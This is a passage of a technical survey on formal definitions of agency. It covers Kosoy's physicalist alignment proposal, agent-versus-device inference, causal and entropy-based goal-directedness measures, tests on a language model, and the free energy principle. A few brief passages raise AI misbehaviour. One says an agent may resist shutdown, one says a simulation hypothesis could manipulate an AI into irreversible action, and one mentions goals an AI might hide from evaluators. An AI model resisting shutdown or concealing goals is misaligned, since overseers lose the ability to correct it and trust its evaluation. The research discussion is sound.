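Kosoy's proposed alignment method, *Physicalist Superimitation*, uses these definitions to specify whose values an AI should serve. For each hypothesis about the universe, the bridge transform gives the programs that the universe runs, and the agency measure identifies which of them are agents. The AI then picks out its user from these agents, discarding any hypothesis that contains no user or more than one, and infers the user's utility function. It chooses the policy with the highest expected utility across the remaining hypotheses, evaluating each with the utility function inferred under that hypothesis.

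The AI identifies its user by causal influence. One computation affects another if its result controls whether the other runs or what input it gets. Kosoy imagines an AI that starts up in a room with one person, who can read everything it prints while it watches them through a camera. The two affect each other quickly and repeatedly, and no other agent has such a connection with the AI at that point. If another agent were in the room, the AI might serve the wrong one. The AI works toward what the user wanted before it could influence them, so it has no incentive to change what they want.

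A common objection is that people don't have utility functions. Kosoy replies that calling an AI "aligned" already assumes that people have fairly definite values. She compares this to the sun's centre of mass, which isn't perfectly well defined either, because nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun. Astronomers still use the concept without trouble. This is a fair defence of treating people as if they had utility functions, but it doesn't show that the measure would find the right values.

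Favouring simpler goals may mean choosing the wrong ones. Suppose a person's behaviour fits two goals equally well: happiness measured by certain chemicals in the brain, and the kind of life the person would choose after long reflection. If the chemical goal takes 300 bits to describe and the other takes 1,000, the measure ranks the chemical goal higher by 700 bits. A person with ordinary abilities may never face a choice where the two goals require different actions, but a powerful AI could face one immediately.

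### What a physicalist agent can want

In its original form, the theory restricts an agent's goals through the *monotonicity principle*, which requires that loss never rise when the universe runs more programs. If α is contained in α′, then α determines at least as many results, so L(γ, α) ≤ L(γ, α′).

For a selfish agent that can have only two experiences, one pleasant and one painful, the principle implies that the painful experience alone is at least as good as no experience, and that having both is at least as good as having only the pleasant one. No outcome is therefore worse than death, and an extra copy of the agent is never bad, even if that copy is in agony. Kosoy and Appel note that this makes it harder to get a selfish agent to accept being shut down.

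The restriction arises because the original bridge transform can show that a program is running but never that it isn't. In the example where the lamp is always on, a closer look might reveal that a chip's temperature depends on the program's output. The transform therefore always allows for the possibility that more programs are running. If the agent's loss function violates the principle, the agent acts as if not running a program were at least as bad as running it.

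People seem to violate the principle, since they can imagine worlds worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel think the most plausible explanation is that humans are not perfect physicalists. They also consider that the formalism may be wrong, that a preference for death may reflect doubt that death is the end, and that one should perhaps just accept the strange conclusions.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the restriction with a "conservative" bridge transform. Roughly, this version starts from the possibilities in which the universe runs as few programs as the hypothesis allows. When the lamp is always on, the program counts as not running, so an agent can prefer no experience to a painful one.

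The drawback is that learning more can overturn a confident conclusion. In a universe with one physical state and one program that has two possible outputs, an agent that knows nothing about the output concludes that the program is not running. If it then learns the output, it concludes that the program is running, although nothing physical has changed. Kosoy and Appel had considered a fix of this kind and expected it to damage the agent's ability to learn. The new version makes the agent's possible goals much more reasonable, but whether it permits good learning guarantees is an open question.

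### Unproved steps and current work

Several steps in the alignment proposal are still conjectures. In theory, an AI could infer a user's goal exactly only if the user were an unlimited optimizer, and such a user would have nothing to gain from help. With a real user, errors in the inferred goal might cancel the benefit of pursuing it more effectively. Kosoy hopes that an AI with faster computing hardware could still improve on the user, but hasn't proved it. She also conjectured that if AIXI would follow the same policy under two utility functions, the functions must be essentially equivalent. She later noted that this conjecture was false as stated, though other versions might hold.

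Kosoy also conjectures that two physicalist agents with similar priors and mostly shared evidence will come to similar beliefs. This matters because she wants the AI to act on roughly the beliefs that its user would reach with the same evidence. A distant agent could run many simulations that make the hypothesis that the AI is in a simulation simple from the AI's viewpoint, persuade the AI that the hypothesis is true, and induce it to take an irreversible action. If the conjecture holds, the AI would not fall for a simulation hypothesis that its user would reject. But this protection depends on the user being a physicalist agent, and Kosoy is unsure whether people are.

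The theory is also far from the systems that companies train. Its complexity measures are uncomputable, and its definitions specify what an agent should optimize without providing an algorithm. Kosoy thinks deep learning may already approximate the kind of prior she wants, but she gives that research a lower priority, partly because many academics already work on it and partly because a breakthrough might make AI more capable. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* identifies the lack of a learning theory as the biggest remaining gap. Nobody has yet proved a regret bound for a physicalist agent, so the part of the agenda on embedded agents lacks the kind of guarantee that motivated it.

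Work on infra-Bayesianism without physicalism has made more progress on learning. Kosoy proved regret bounds for a version of the bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. *Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory*, which she announced in April 2025, extends to infra-Bayesian agents a general method for determining how much regret a learner must incur. *Ambiguous Online Learning*, which she announced in June, came out of her search for a language that can describe complicated worlds while keeping planning and learning computationally feasible. She still considered that problem wide open when she reviewed the agenda's progress. In *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Gergely Szűcs applies the physicalist theory to quantum mechanics and calls the framework "still somewhat tentative".

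Kosoy has since renamed the physicalist theory Formal Computational Realism and the alignment proposal Computational Superimitation. She leads research at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL) and says the agenda has more problems ready to work on than it has researchers. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, she asked for money to hire the laboratory's third researcher, but the appeal raised nothing.

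## Inferring goals from behaviour: causal and predictive definitions

Kosoy uses an agency measure to infer a program's goal from how well that goal explains the program's policy. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had earlier defended a similar idea without the mathematics. An observer who takes his *intentional stance* treats a system as a rational agent, supposing that it has certain beliefs and desires and predicting that it will do what it should, given them. For Dennett, ascribing a goal to the system is justified to the extent that it helps the observer predict the system's behaviour. An observer who takes the *physical stance* instead makes predictions from the laws of physics and the system's physical make-up.

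*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares the two stances on three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws directly predict the path of a falling stone, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground would not explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "switch the heater on below the set temperature" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions. The Go program AlphaGo contains a network that plays well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of this network would be a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short. A system that only reacts to its input, such as the chess player that looks up its moves in a table, can therefore have a goal in Dennett's sense.

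### Agent or device

Orseau and colleagues turn the choice of stance into a calculation. A *device* follows a rule that gives the probability of each output from the inputs and outputs so far. An *agent* has a utility function and takes one of the best available actions, except for a fraction ε of the time. Let M_d be the probability of the observed actions averaged over all the devices under consideration, and M_g the same average over all the agents. If both kinds of explanation are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

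P(agent | actions) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Suppose a mouse chooses between left and right twenty times and always goes to the side with the cheese. Suppose also that "reach the cheese" is the only possible goal, that every error rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and that the agent and device explanations are equally likely at the start. The agent explanation then gives the twenty choices a probability of 1/21. The device explanation has a separate unknown rule for each situation. If the cheese was on each side ten times, there are two rules to learn, and the choices have a probability of 1/11 × 1/11 = 1/121. The probability that the mouse is an agent is therefore 85%. If each trial instead uses a different maze, the agent explanation still gives a probability of 1/21, because the same goal predicts the choice in every maze. The device explanation needs twenty rules and gives a probability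 of 1 in 2²⁰, so the odds are about 50,000 to 1 in favour of the agent.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a simulated object moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible goals were the balloons, and the possible devices reacted only to their last move and the kind of cell in front of them. When the object ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured a device by more than 200 million to 1. When it went straight to a balloon, they favoured an agent by about 940 to 1. When it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, the odds still favoured an agent by almost 100,000 to 1, because hardly any simple reactive rule would have reached that balloon.

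The result depends on which devices are in the comparison. If they include every computer program, weighted by length, some of them will plan towards a goal. Any agent is then also a device, with a description longer by at most a fixed amount, so the agent explanation can never beat the device explanation by more than that amount. One remedy is to penalise devices for the time they take to run. But if agents are not penalised for planning, everything may start to look like an agent, so Orseau and colleagues suggest an extra penalty on complicated goals. The boundary between agents and devices therefore depends partly on how heavily the observer penalises computation, which Orseau and colleagues accept, calling the question observer-relative.

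### Changing what actions do

The Bayesian comparison uses only what a system actually did. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that the comparison may therefore mistake a lucky accident for an agent. A rock of the right size to block a pipe is optimal for reducing the flow of water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

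Causal diagrams make this precise. In a *causal Bayesian network*, each variable is a node, arrows run from causes to effects, and each node has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of values of its direct causes. An *intervention* replaces one of these tables and leaves the others unchanged. A *causal influence diagram* sorts the nodes into chance nodes, decision nodes and utility nodes. A decision node has no table until someone supplies a policy, and the agent's utility is the sum of the utility nodes.

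Kenton and colleagues give the example of a mouse standing on the middle of three icy squares. The mouse chooses left or right (D). It moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way, ending at position X. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse's utility (U) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if not. The graph has arrows from D to X and from X to U. Choosing right gives a 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 chance of getting the cheese, and choosing left gives 0.30.

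The experimenter usually starts with a network in which no node is labelled "decision" or "utility". To find out which labels fit, the experimenter changes the tables and gives the mouse enough trials to learn about the change. If the cheese is now usually on the left, a mouse that wants cheese will switch to left. It will also switch if the ice gets so slippery that three moves in four go the wrong way. These responses suggest that D is a decision. To find out what the decision is for, the experimenter makes the cheese independent of the mouse's position. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. Finally, the experimenter removes every effect of the mouse's choice. A system that still changes its behaviour when the cheese moves isn't doing so because of what its behaviour achieves.

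Kenton and colleagues prove that a version of this procedure recovers the correct diagram, including which nodes belong to which agent. The proof assumes that every agent responds optimally to every change, and that experimenters can make all the necessary changes and make the agents aware of them. Few real systems meet these conditions.

The thermostat fails the test, because its policy stays the same when someone connects it to an air conditioner instead of a heater. But engineers who knew about the air conditioner would have designed a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is not an agent by itself, although the thermostat together with the process that created it is one. They say the same of a policy produced by reinforcement learning, which generally stops adapting once training ends. On this view, simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from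 the process that created them.

It isn't always clear what counts as adapting. Suppose a thermostat has an extra wire that signals whether a heater or an air conditioner is attached, and its rule reverses when the signal changes. If we treat the signal as an ordinary input, the thermostat has one fixed policy. If we treat it as information that the environment now works differently, the thermostat adapts, and is an agent with respect to that change. The same problem arises when a language model reads in its instructions that two buttons have swapped functions and presses the other one, because its weights stay fixed. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* makes the criticism in general terms, arguing that Kenton and colleagues don't define what makes a variable a "mechanism", and that their procedure can find an agent in one diagram of a causal model and none in another diagram of essentially the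 same model.

### Evidence for a goal in bits

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* avoids this problem by using ordinary causal networks, and it measures goal-directedness by degree instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. Its measure, *maximum-entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is how much better a goal predicts a system's decisions than random guessing does.

A goal makes no definite prediction until we say how well the system pursues it. For each level of expected utility that is possible, MEG therefore uses the most random policy that achieves that level, so as to assume nothing else about the system. For a single decision between options d with expected utilities u(d), these policies have the form

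π′(d) = e^(β·u(d)) / Σ e^(β·u(d′))

When β is 0 the choice is random. As β grows, the policy picks the best option more and more reliably, and negative values favour the worst option. The goal-directedness of a policy π is then

MEG(π) = max over π′ of E[ Σ (log₂ π′(D) − log₂ (1/n)) ]

The sum runs over the system's decisions D, each with n options, and the expectation is over what the system does when it follows π. The probability π′(D) is conditional on what the system had observed when it made the decision.

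Suppose a mouse chooses between two sides and goes to the cheese 90% of the time, with a utility of 1 for success and −1 for failure. The best-fitting β is ln 3, or about 1.1, because it gives success a probability of 3/(3 + 1/3) = 0.9. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices is 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = −0.47. Random guessing gives −1, so the MEG score is the difference, 0.53 bits. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 1 bit, and one that chooses at random scores 0. The scores of separate choices add up, so a hundred choices at 90% score 53 bits. MEG therefore measures evidence, and larger tasks allow higher scores.

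Doubling all the utilities or adding a constant to them doesn't change the score, which is zero for any goal the system can't affect. Reversing the goal doesn't change the score either, so a mouse that goes to the cheese 10% of the time scores 0.53 bits too. Suppose each of the rewired thermostat's decisions has a utility of 1 if it brings the room closer to 20 °C than the alternative would, and −1 otherwise. The thermostat scores 1 bit per decision whether it controls a heater and is always right or controls an air conditioner and is always wrong. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* mentions the simple correction of making the score negative whenever a policy does worse than chance. The thermostat's score would then fall from 1 to −1 when someone replaced the heater with the air conditioner.

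When the goal is unknown, the evaluator specifies a class of utility functions and takes the highest score that any of them achieves. The class can't be too broad. If it includes every utility function over the system's own actions, any policy that never randomises gets the maximum score. This is the same triviality problem that arises for utility functions over histories. Measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would therefore tell us little. The evaluator has to use utility functions over variables outside the system, such as who gets the cheese.

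The evaluator doesn't need to watch those variables far into the future. If the system's actions affect next week only through tomorrow's state, its goal-directedness score is at least as high for tomorrow's state as for next week's. Any goal it has for next week therefore also gives it goals for tomorrow, which an evaluator could detect by then.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* includes a test on CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares in which an agent must reach a goal square while wind blows it towards a cliff. The researchers computed the best policy for goal regions of one to four squares and scored it in nats, each worth about 1.44 bits:

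| Squares in the goal region | Score for the true reward | Best score found over a class of rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Larger goal regions are easier to reach, so reaching one is usually weaker evidence that the policy was trying to. The last column stays high because the policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal containing only those squares predicts its moves better than the full region does. So the goal that best predicts a policy need not be the one that produced it. The search through the class of rewards used a small neural network and can miss the best reward, which is presumably why the first row scores lower in the last column.

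MEG also depends on the situations in which the evaluator observes the system. Two policies that differ only in their first move may then visit different parts of the environment and get very different scores. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* suggests combining MEG with interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues, since a real goal should still predict behaviour when the situation changes.

### Beliefs assigned to a machine's states

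The definitions so far use only a system's behaviour. In 2022, Martin Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo proposed one that also uses the system's internal states. They consider a Moore machine, a device whose output depends only on its internal state and whose next state depends on its current state and input. According to *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, the definition depends on whether one can interpret the machine's internal states as beliefs about the hidden states of a partially observable Markov decision process.

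Roughly, an interpretation assigns each internal state of the machine a probability distribution over the hidden states. It is consistent if the machine's state changes always update the assigned beliefs according to Bayes' rule. The machine can also count as solving the decision problem if, in each state, it outputs the best action given the belief assigned to that state.

Suppose a machine has two states, A and B. A smell from the left puts it in A and a smell from the right puts it in B, and it goes left in A and right in B. Before each smell, someone moves a piece of cheese to the left or right at random, and the smell comes from the cheese's side 80% of the time. We can then interpret A as "the cheese is 80% likely to be on the left" and B as "the cheese is 80% likely to be on the right". Under this interpretation, every change of state agrees with Bayes' rule and every move is the best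 one, so the machine solves the problem of finding the cheese.

If the cheese stays where it is, the same machine doesn't solve the problem. The probability that the cheese is on the left should be 80% after one smell from the left and 94% after two, but the machine is in state A both times. Only certainty would stay the same after another smell from the left. If A means certainty that the cheese is on the left, a smell from the right can't change that, so B must mean the same thing. But the machine goes right in B, which would then be the wrong move.

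Whether an interpretation is consistent is a mathematical fact, but a machine can have many consistent interpretations. The two-state machine would also solve the problem if smells were correct 70% or 90% of the time. It would even solve a problem in which the goal was to avoid the cheese and smells usually came from the wrong side. As Levine notes, we can infer an agent's world model from its behaviour if we know its goal, but we cannot infer both the model and the goal from behaviour alone.

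### Measurements on language models

Levine thinks the intentional stance is increasingly useful for AI agents. When an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. The failure alone doesn't show whether the agent was pursuing some other goal or was incapable of booking the right flight.

In 2025, Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed a way to separate goal-directedness from ability in language models. As Rajcic and Søgaard describe it, the evaluator first estimates a model's abilities in controlled settings, then works out how well it would perform if it used them fully, and compares this with its actual performance. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model completes each of them 90% of the time when tested separately. If it used its abilities fully, it would complete the whole task about 35% of the time. If it succeeds only 20% of the time, the shortfall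 suggests that it isn't using them fully. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Everitt and colleagues found goal-directedness to be measurably distinct from performance and to carry over from one task to another.

Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, navigate grids with walls. The model saw the whole grid as text and moved one square at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, with six densities of walls. For each combination of size and density, they ran the model ten times on each of ten grids. On average, 97.3% of its moves were optimal on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. All of its moves were optimal when there were no walls, but only 66.6% were in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal,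 made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to quirks of the layout.

The model was less reliable when the grid contained something that looked like a goal. When a door blocked the way and the model needed a key, it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. A measure based only on the goal in the prompt would count these moves as errors, although many of them would be expected if the model had a second goal.

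To test whether the model's mistakes came from false beliefs, they trained a classifier to reconstruct the grid from its internal activations. The classifier identified around 70% of the squares correctly, and on average placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions. They then worked out the best moves on the reconstructed grid and found that 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of the failures came from an inaccurate map and not from a lack of goal-directedness.

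This evidence is suggestive but not strong. The model has only four moves to choose from, so a wrong map will make some mistakes look optimal by chance. The real grid also predicted the model's moves better than the reconstructed one (86.9% against 82.5%, averaged across grid sizes). The reconstruction did better than the real grid when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but this also makes more moves count as optimal. Editing the activations at a single layer, at the positions from which the researchers had read the map, didn't change the model's behaviour. The classifier may therefore have found information that the model does not use in that form.

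### Does a score describe the system?

Besides the granularity of goals, Rajcic and Søgaard offer several awkward cases as reasons to think that a measurement of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system. In one, they replace the mouse's cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Random movement is then as good as any other strategy, and they say that whether the mouse is goal-directed depends on how we set up the model. However, MEG gives a clear answer for a stated utility function. If every policy reaches the black hole, all policies have the same expected utility, the most random of them is a coin toss, and the score is zero.

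Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that each decide where to go by predicting the other. The amount of calculation then grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious practical problem for measuring AI agents that work together, but a quantity can be well defined even if it is impractical to compute. They themselves say that failing to measure something does not show that it is absent.

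They argue, more fundamentally, that measuring goals conflicts with Dennett's view. If ascribing a goal is only a useful way to predict a system, several incompatible ascriptions may predict it equally well, and none of them can be the one that a measurement detects. Orseau and colleagues' results show how much the observer's assumptions can matter. One of their simulated objects headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The object was overwhelmingly likely to be an agent if the possible agents included ones that change goals, but overwhelmingly likely to be a device if each agent had to keep one goal throughout.

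A score that depends on a choice of framework can still be objective once someone has made that choice. The speed of a train depends on whether one measures it from the platform or from another train, but two people who use the same reference point will get the same speed. Similarly, once evaluators have fixed the environment, the variables and the class of goals, the system's policy determines its MEG score. Two people who disagree about whether the mouse "really" wants cheese will both calculate 0.53 bits. Both will also calculate zero for a mouse that moves at random, so the scores reflect a difference between the mice rather than between observers. Rajcic and Søgaard come close to accepting this when they allow that such measures can be useful tools if researchers make the assumptions prominent and use the measures only in appropriate settings.

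The reply does not help evaluators choose the class of goals, which is hardest in the cases that matter most. A high score shows that some goal in the class predicts what the system did in the situations tested, but a low score doesn't rule out a goal that nobody thought to include, such as one that an AI system has reason to hide. A high score may also belong to the wrong goal. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow. If the cheese is the only yellow thing in the maze, "find cheese" and "find something yellow" get the same score, and an evaluator needs to add a yellow sponge to tell them apart.

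## The free energy principle and active inference

Biehl and Virgo's definition lets an observer interpret a machine's internal states as beliefs if those states change in the right way. For about twenty years the neuroscientist Karl Friston has argued that a similar interpretation is available for any physical system that keeps its form over time and has a suitable boundary. This claim is the *free energy principle*. *Active inference* is a model that describes an agent's perception and action as ways of reducing a quantity called free energy. People often present the two together, but the model can be useful even if the principle is false. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) points out that its objections to the principle do not affect models that simply assume an agent minimizes free energy.

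### Perception

Suppose a box either contains cheese or is empty, with equal probability. A mouse sniffs it. If there is cheese, the mouse smells it 80% of the time, and if the box is empty, the mouse thinks it smells cheese 20% of the time. This time it smells nothing. It had given this observation a probability of 0.5, so its surprise is 1 bit. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the box contains cheese is now 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.

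With two hidden states this calculation is easy, but in general it requires a sum over every possible state of the world. An active-inference agent avoids the sum. It considers only a limited family of beliefs and adopts the belief q with the lowest *variational free energy*:

F(q, x) = Σ q(z) [log₂ q(z) − log₂ p(x, z)] = KL(q(z) ‖ p(z | x)) − log₂ p(x)

Here z is the hidden state, x is the observation and p is the agent's model of the world. The last term is the surprise of the observation. KL divergence is never negative, so free energy is never less than surprise. Changing q does not change the surprise, so lowering the free energy this way brings q closer to the exact posterior p(z | x).

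In the example, the joint probability p(x, z) is 0.1 for smelling nothing when the box has cheese and 0.4 for smelling nothing when it is empty. If the mouse keeps its original belief that the probability of cheese is 0.5, its free energy is 1.32 bits, of which 1 bit is surprise and 0.32 bits is divergence from the exact answer. Changing that probability to the exact answer, 0.2, lowers the free energy to 1 bit. A simpler mouse that could only be certain would conclude that the box is empty, because "certainly empty" has a free energy of 1.32 bits and "certainly cheese" has 3.32.

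### Action

To choose actions, the agent also needs a *goal distribution* g, which gives high probability to the observations it wants. It prefers policies with low *expected free energy*:

G(π) = Σₜ E[−log₂ g(xₜ)] − Σₜ I(zₜ; xₜ)

The goal term is the expected surprise of future observations, measured against the goal distribution g. The information term is the mutual information between each observation and the hidden state, so it favors policies from which the agent expects to learn. Levine gives the example of a creature whose goal distribution is concentrated on a body temperature of 37 °C, so it finds cold surprising and puts on a coat.

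Wentworth's construction, g(x) = 2^u(x) / Z, turns any utility function on a finite set of observations into a goal distribution. Without the information term, the agent would therefore maximize expected utility. For example, utilities of 1 for cheese, 0.3 for a crumb and 0 for nothing give a Z of 4.23, goal probabilities of 0.47, 0.29 and 0.24, and surprises of 1.08, 1.78 and 2.08 bits.

Having smelled nothing, the mouse can either eat a crumb or open the box:

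| Action | Expected utility | Goal term (bits) | Information (bits) | Expected free energy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat the crumb | 0.30 | 1.78 | 0 | 1.78 |
| Open the box | 0.20 | 1.88 | 0.72 | 1.16 |

An expected-utility maximizer would eat the crumb, but the active-inference mouse opens the box. If this is its last meal, it gives up 0.1 units of expected utility for information it can't use. But suppose it will face the same choice tomorrow, and tomorrow's box will contain cheese if and only if today's does. Opening the box today then gives an expected total of 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.64, against 0.60 for eating crumbs on both days. An expected-utility maximizer that planned for both days would also open the box. Levine therefore describes the information term as a substitute for planning that takes less computation.

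The substitute is crude because the agent values a bit of information equally whether or not it can use it. With these utilities, the mouse would ignore a piece of cheese in plain view (1.08 bits) to open a box that was as likely to be empty as full (0.58 bits). Multiplying all the utilities by ten would fix this, because the mouse would then have to give up 5 units of expected utility for the same single bit. Such a rescaling makes no difference in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, but here it changes what the agent does, so whoever specifies the goal must also decide how much utility a bit of information is worth.

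De Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, derives a closely related formula by minimizing ordinary variational free energy for an agent with additional prior beliefs that favour informative observations. The preference for information therefore comes from those extra beliefs, although he argues that they arise naturally when agents are nested inside larger agents.

### The dark room

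A well-known objection to the free energy principle is that an animal that minimized surprise would find a dark, quiet room and stay there. For example, a mouse that never left its burrow and correctly predicted that it would find no food there would never be surprised.

The usual reply is that active inference measures surprise against the goal distribution, not the agent's own predictions. By that measure, finding nothing is the most surprising of the mouse's three outcomes, at 2.08 bits. The mouse also learns nothing by staying in an unchanging burrow, so it has two reasons to leave.

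This answers the objection, but the answer depends mostly on the goal distribution. If that distribution were concentrated on darkness and silence, the mouse would stay in its burrow. The claim that animals minimize expected free energy therefore predicts very little until someone specifies what the animal wants, a weakness it shares with utility maximization. Friston, Parr and colleagues (2025) themselves call the principle's description of self-organization "somewhat tautological" in *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning*. They treat the principle as a practical recipe in which a designer specifies the preferred states, and standard algorithms then compute what to believe and do.

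### From physics to inference

The free energy principle is supposed to explain why such a description should fit physical systems at all. It divides the world into external states e, sensory states s, active states a and internal states i. The sensory and active states together form a *Markov blanket*, b, if the inside and the outside are statistically independent once b is known:

p(e, i | b) = p(e | b) p(i | b)

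For example, the state of a thermostat's circuit is evidence about the weather, but someone who already knows the thermometer reading and whether the heater is on learns nothing more about the weather from the circuit.

De Vries sets out the argument from three assumptions. The whole system changes according to a fixed rule plus random noise, the long-run probability p of each state stays constant, and there is a Markov blanket. Noise tends to spread a system over more and more states, so if the probabilities stay constant, something must be counteracting the noise. Under suitable conditions, the non-random part of the motion has the form

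f = (Γ + Q) ∇ log p

The matrix Γ drives the system towards more probable states, and Q moves it among equally probable ones. A marble in a constantly shaken bowl, for instance, keeps returning towards the bottom and may also circle at a constant height.

The blanket prevents external states from directly affecting internal and active ones. Averaging over the external states then gives, apart from any circulation,

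di/dt ∝ ∇ᵢ log p(s, a, i)

and a matching equation for the active states. The internal and active states therefore tend to move towards more probable combinations, which means towards lower surprise.

An observer can add beliefs to this account by assigning to each internal state i a probability distribution q(e | i) over external states. If the motion described above reduces variational free energy under some such assignment, the observer can describe the inside of the system as inferring the outside, and its actions as making its sensations match its predictions. De Vries says that the dynamics do not require this interpretation, and that for an artificial agent the assignment is a design decision. The independence condition is also symmetric between inside and outside, so it does not by itself show which side is the agent. An observer could equally call the weather the inside and the thermostat's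 circuit the outside.

### Technical objections

Biehl and colleagues examined Friston's 2013 version of the argument. They found that papers on the principle define a Markov blanket in two ways. Some require that the inside and outside influence each other only through the blanket, while others require the statistical independence given above. Neither condition implies the other. In one of their examples, a linear system with four variables, the inside and outside do not directly influence each other, but a correlation of about 0.15 remains between them when the blanket is held fixed. This is possible because both sides still depend on earlier blanket states, which cannot be recovered from the present one.

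The 2013 argument also needs an assignment of beliefs q(e | i) that makes free energy account for the system's motion. Biehl and colleagues construct systems for which no such assignment exists, even when both blanket conditions hold. In other systems such an assignment exists, but the beliefs can be arbitrarily far from the correct ones. Friston had inferred that the divergence between them must be zero because it does not change as the internal and active states change, but a constant divergence need not be zero.

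Later versions of the principle assign the belief to the *most likely* internal state given the blanket. Biehl and colleagues call this a different proposal, which their counterexamples do not refute. But the blanket determines the most likely internal state, so that state cannot contain more information about the outside than the blanket does. This makes it unclear in what sense the inside of the system holds the belief.

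Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, tested how often the newer argument's conditions hold in linear systems with weak connections, which are about the simplest systems that could satisfy them. The conditions held only in "a very narrow space of parameters". The main difficulty is that the argument requires the circulating part of the motion to stay within each of the four groups of states, which in these systems makes the connections between groups symmetric. If an animal's muscles directly affect the environment, the environment must directly affect the muscles to the same degree. But the principle's division of the world lets the environment affect the muscles only through the senses, so the muscles can't directly affect the environment. By the same reasoning, the senses can't directly affect the animal's internal states.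 Biehl and colleagues derive the same result, and doubt that the "sensory" and "active" states in such a system should be called that.

Aguilera and colleagues consider another problem more important. The argument treats the system's average motion, given the state of its blanket, as if it were the change over time in the system's most likely state. Suppose a room warms through 20 °C every morning and cools through it at the same rate every evening. The average rate of change at 20 °C is zero, although the temperature is always rising or falling when it reaches that value. Predicting what happens next requires knowing what happened before, which the average leaves out. In simulations, a variable that followed the average motion soon drifted away from the state it was supposed to track.

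### Replies

Friston and his collaborators answered Biehl and colleagues in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020). Proponents have also weakened the central claim, holding only that systems appear to perform inference on average. Aguilera and colleagues compare this to saying that a population's behaviour maximizes fitness on average, from which we can infer little about what any individual organism will do.

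*Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima* (Ramstead and Sakthivadivel, 2022) discusses the ambiguity that Aguilera and colleagues found in how the literature describes the motion of the most likely state, but argues that these critics misinterpret the relation between surprise and free energy. *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle* (Sakthivadivel, 2022) accepts that the critics' derivations are largely correct and that the usual version of the principle does not suit certain simple systems. It conjectures that a version about whole paths through time, instead of states at a moment, would avoid the problem.

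Friston and colleagues now use a version of the principle based on paths. Tschantz and Buckley, two of the 2021 critics, co-wrote the group's 2025 paper. The paper acknowledges that nobody has established a comparable description for some important classes of open systems, including certain systems of reacting and diffusing chemicals. This is a substantial retreat from the claim that the principle applies to anything that persists.

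Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues raise a more philosophical objection, that proponents treat a statistical boundary as if it were a physical one. A Markov blanket is a property of a probability model, so it can change when a scientist chooses different variables. The technical results support this objection. As Aguilera and colleagues note, a system can have a physical interface such as a cell membrane without having a Markov blanket, and can have a Markov blanket even though its inside and outside interact directly. Models with blankets can still be useful, for example for a robot whose designer knows where its sensors and motors are, but researchers looking for an unknown agent inside a larger system can't rely on a blanket to mark its edge.

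### Uses in AI since 2025

Recent work on AI mostly uses the model and does not depend on the disputed derivation. Friston and colleagues (2025) describe a way for an agent to learn a model of the world from nothing. The agent adds to its model only when it can't otherwise explain a new observation, and keeps the transitions that lead from one goal state to another without passing through states it is meant to avoid. They suggest that such an approach may learn more efficiently than reinforcement learning, but they illustrate it on only one small arcade game, which is too little to settle the question.

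De Vries argues that active inference suits robots because a robot can carry it out through many small local calculations and still act sensibly if it has to stop calculating early or runs short of power. He describes how a team of football robots might work, but does not benchmark the approach against existing methods.

In alignment research, *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) bases a theory of how minds differ on active inference, because the same free energy covers perception, learning and action. *Active Inference* (2026) considers the framework as a method for characterizing the agency of AI systems.

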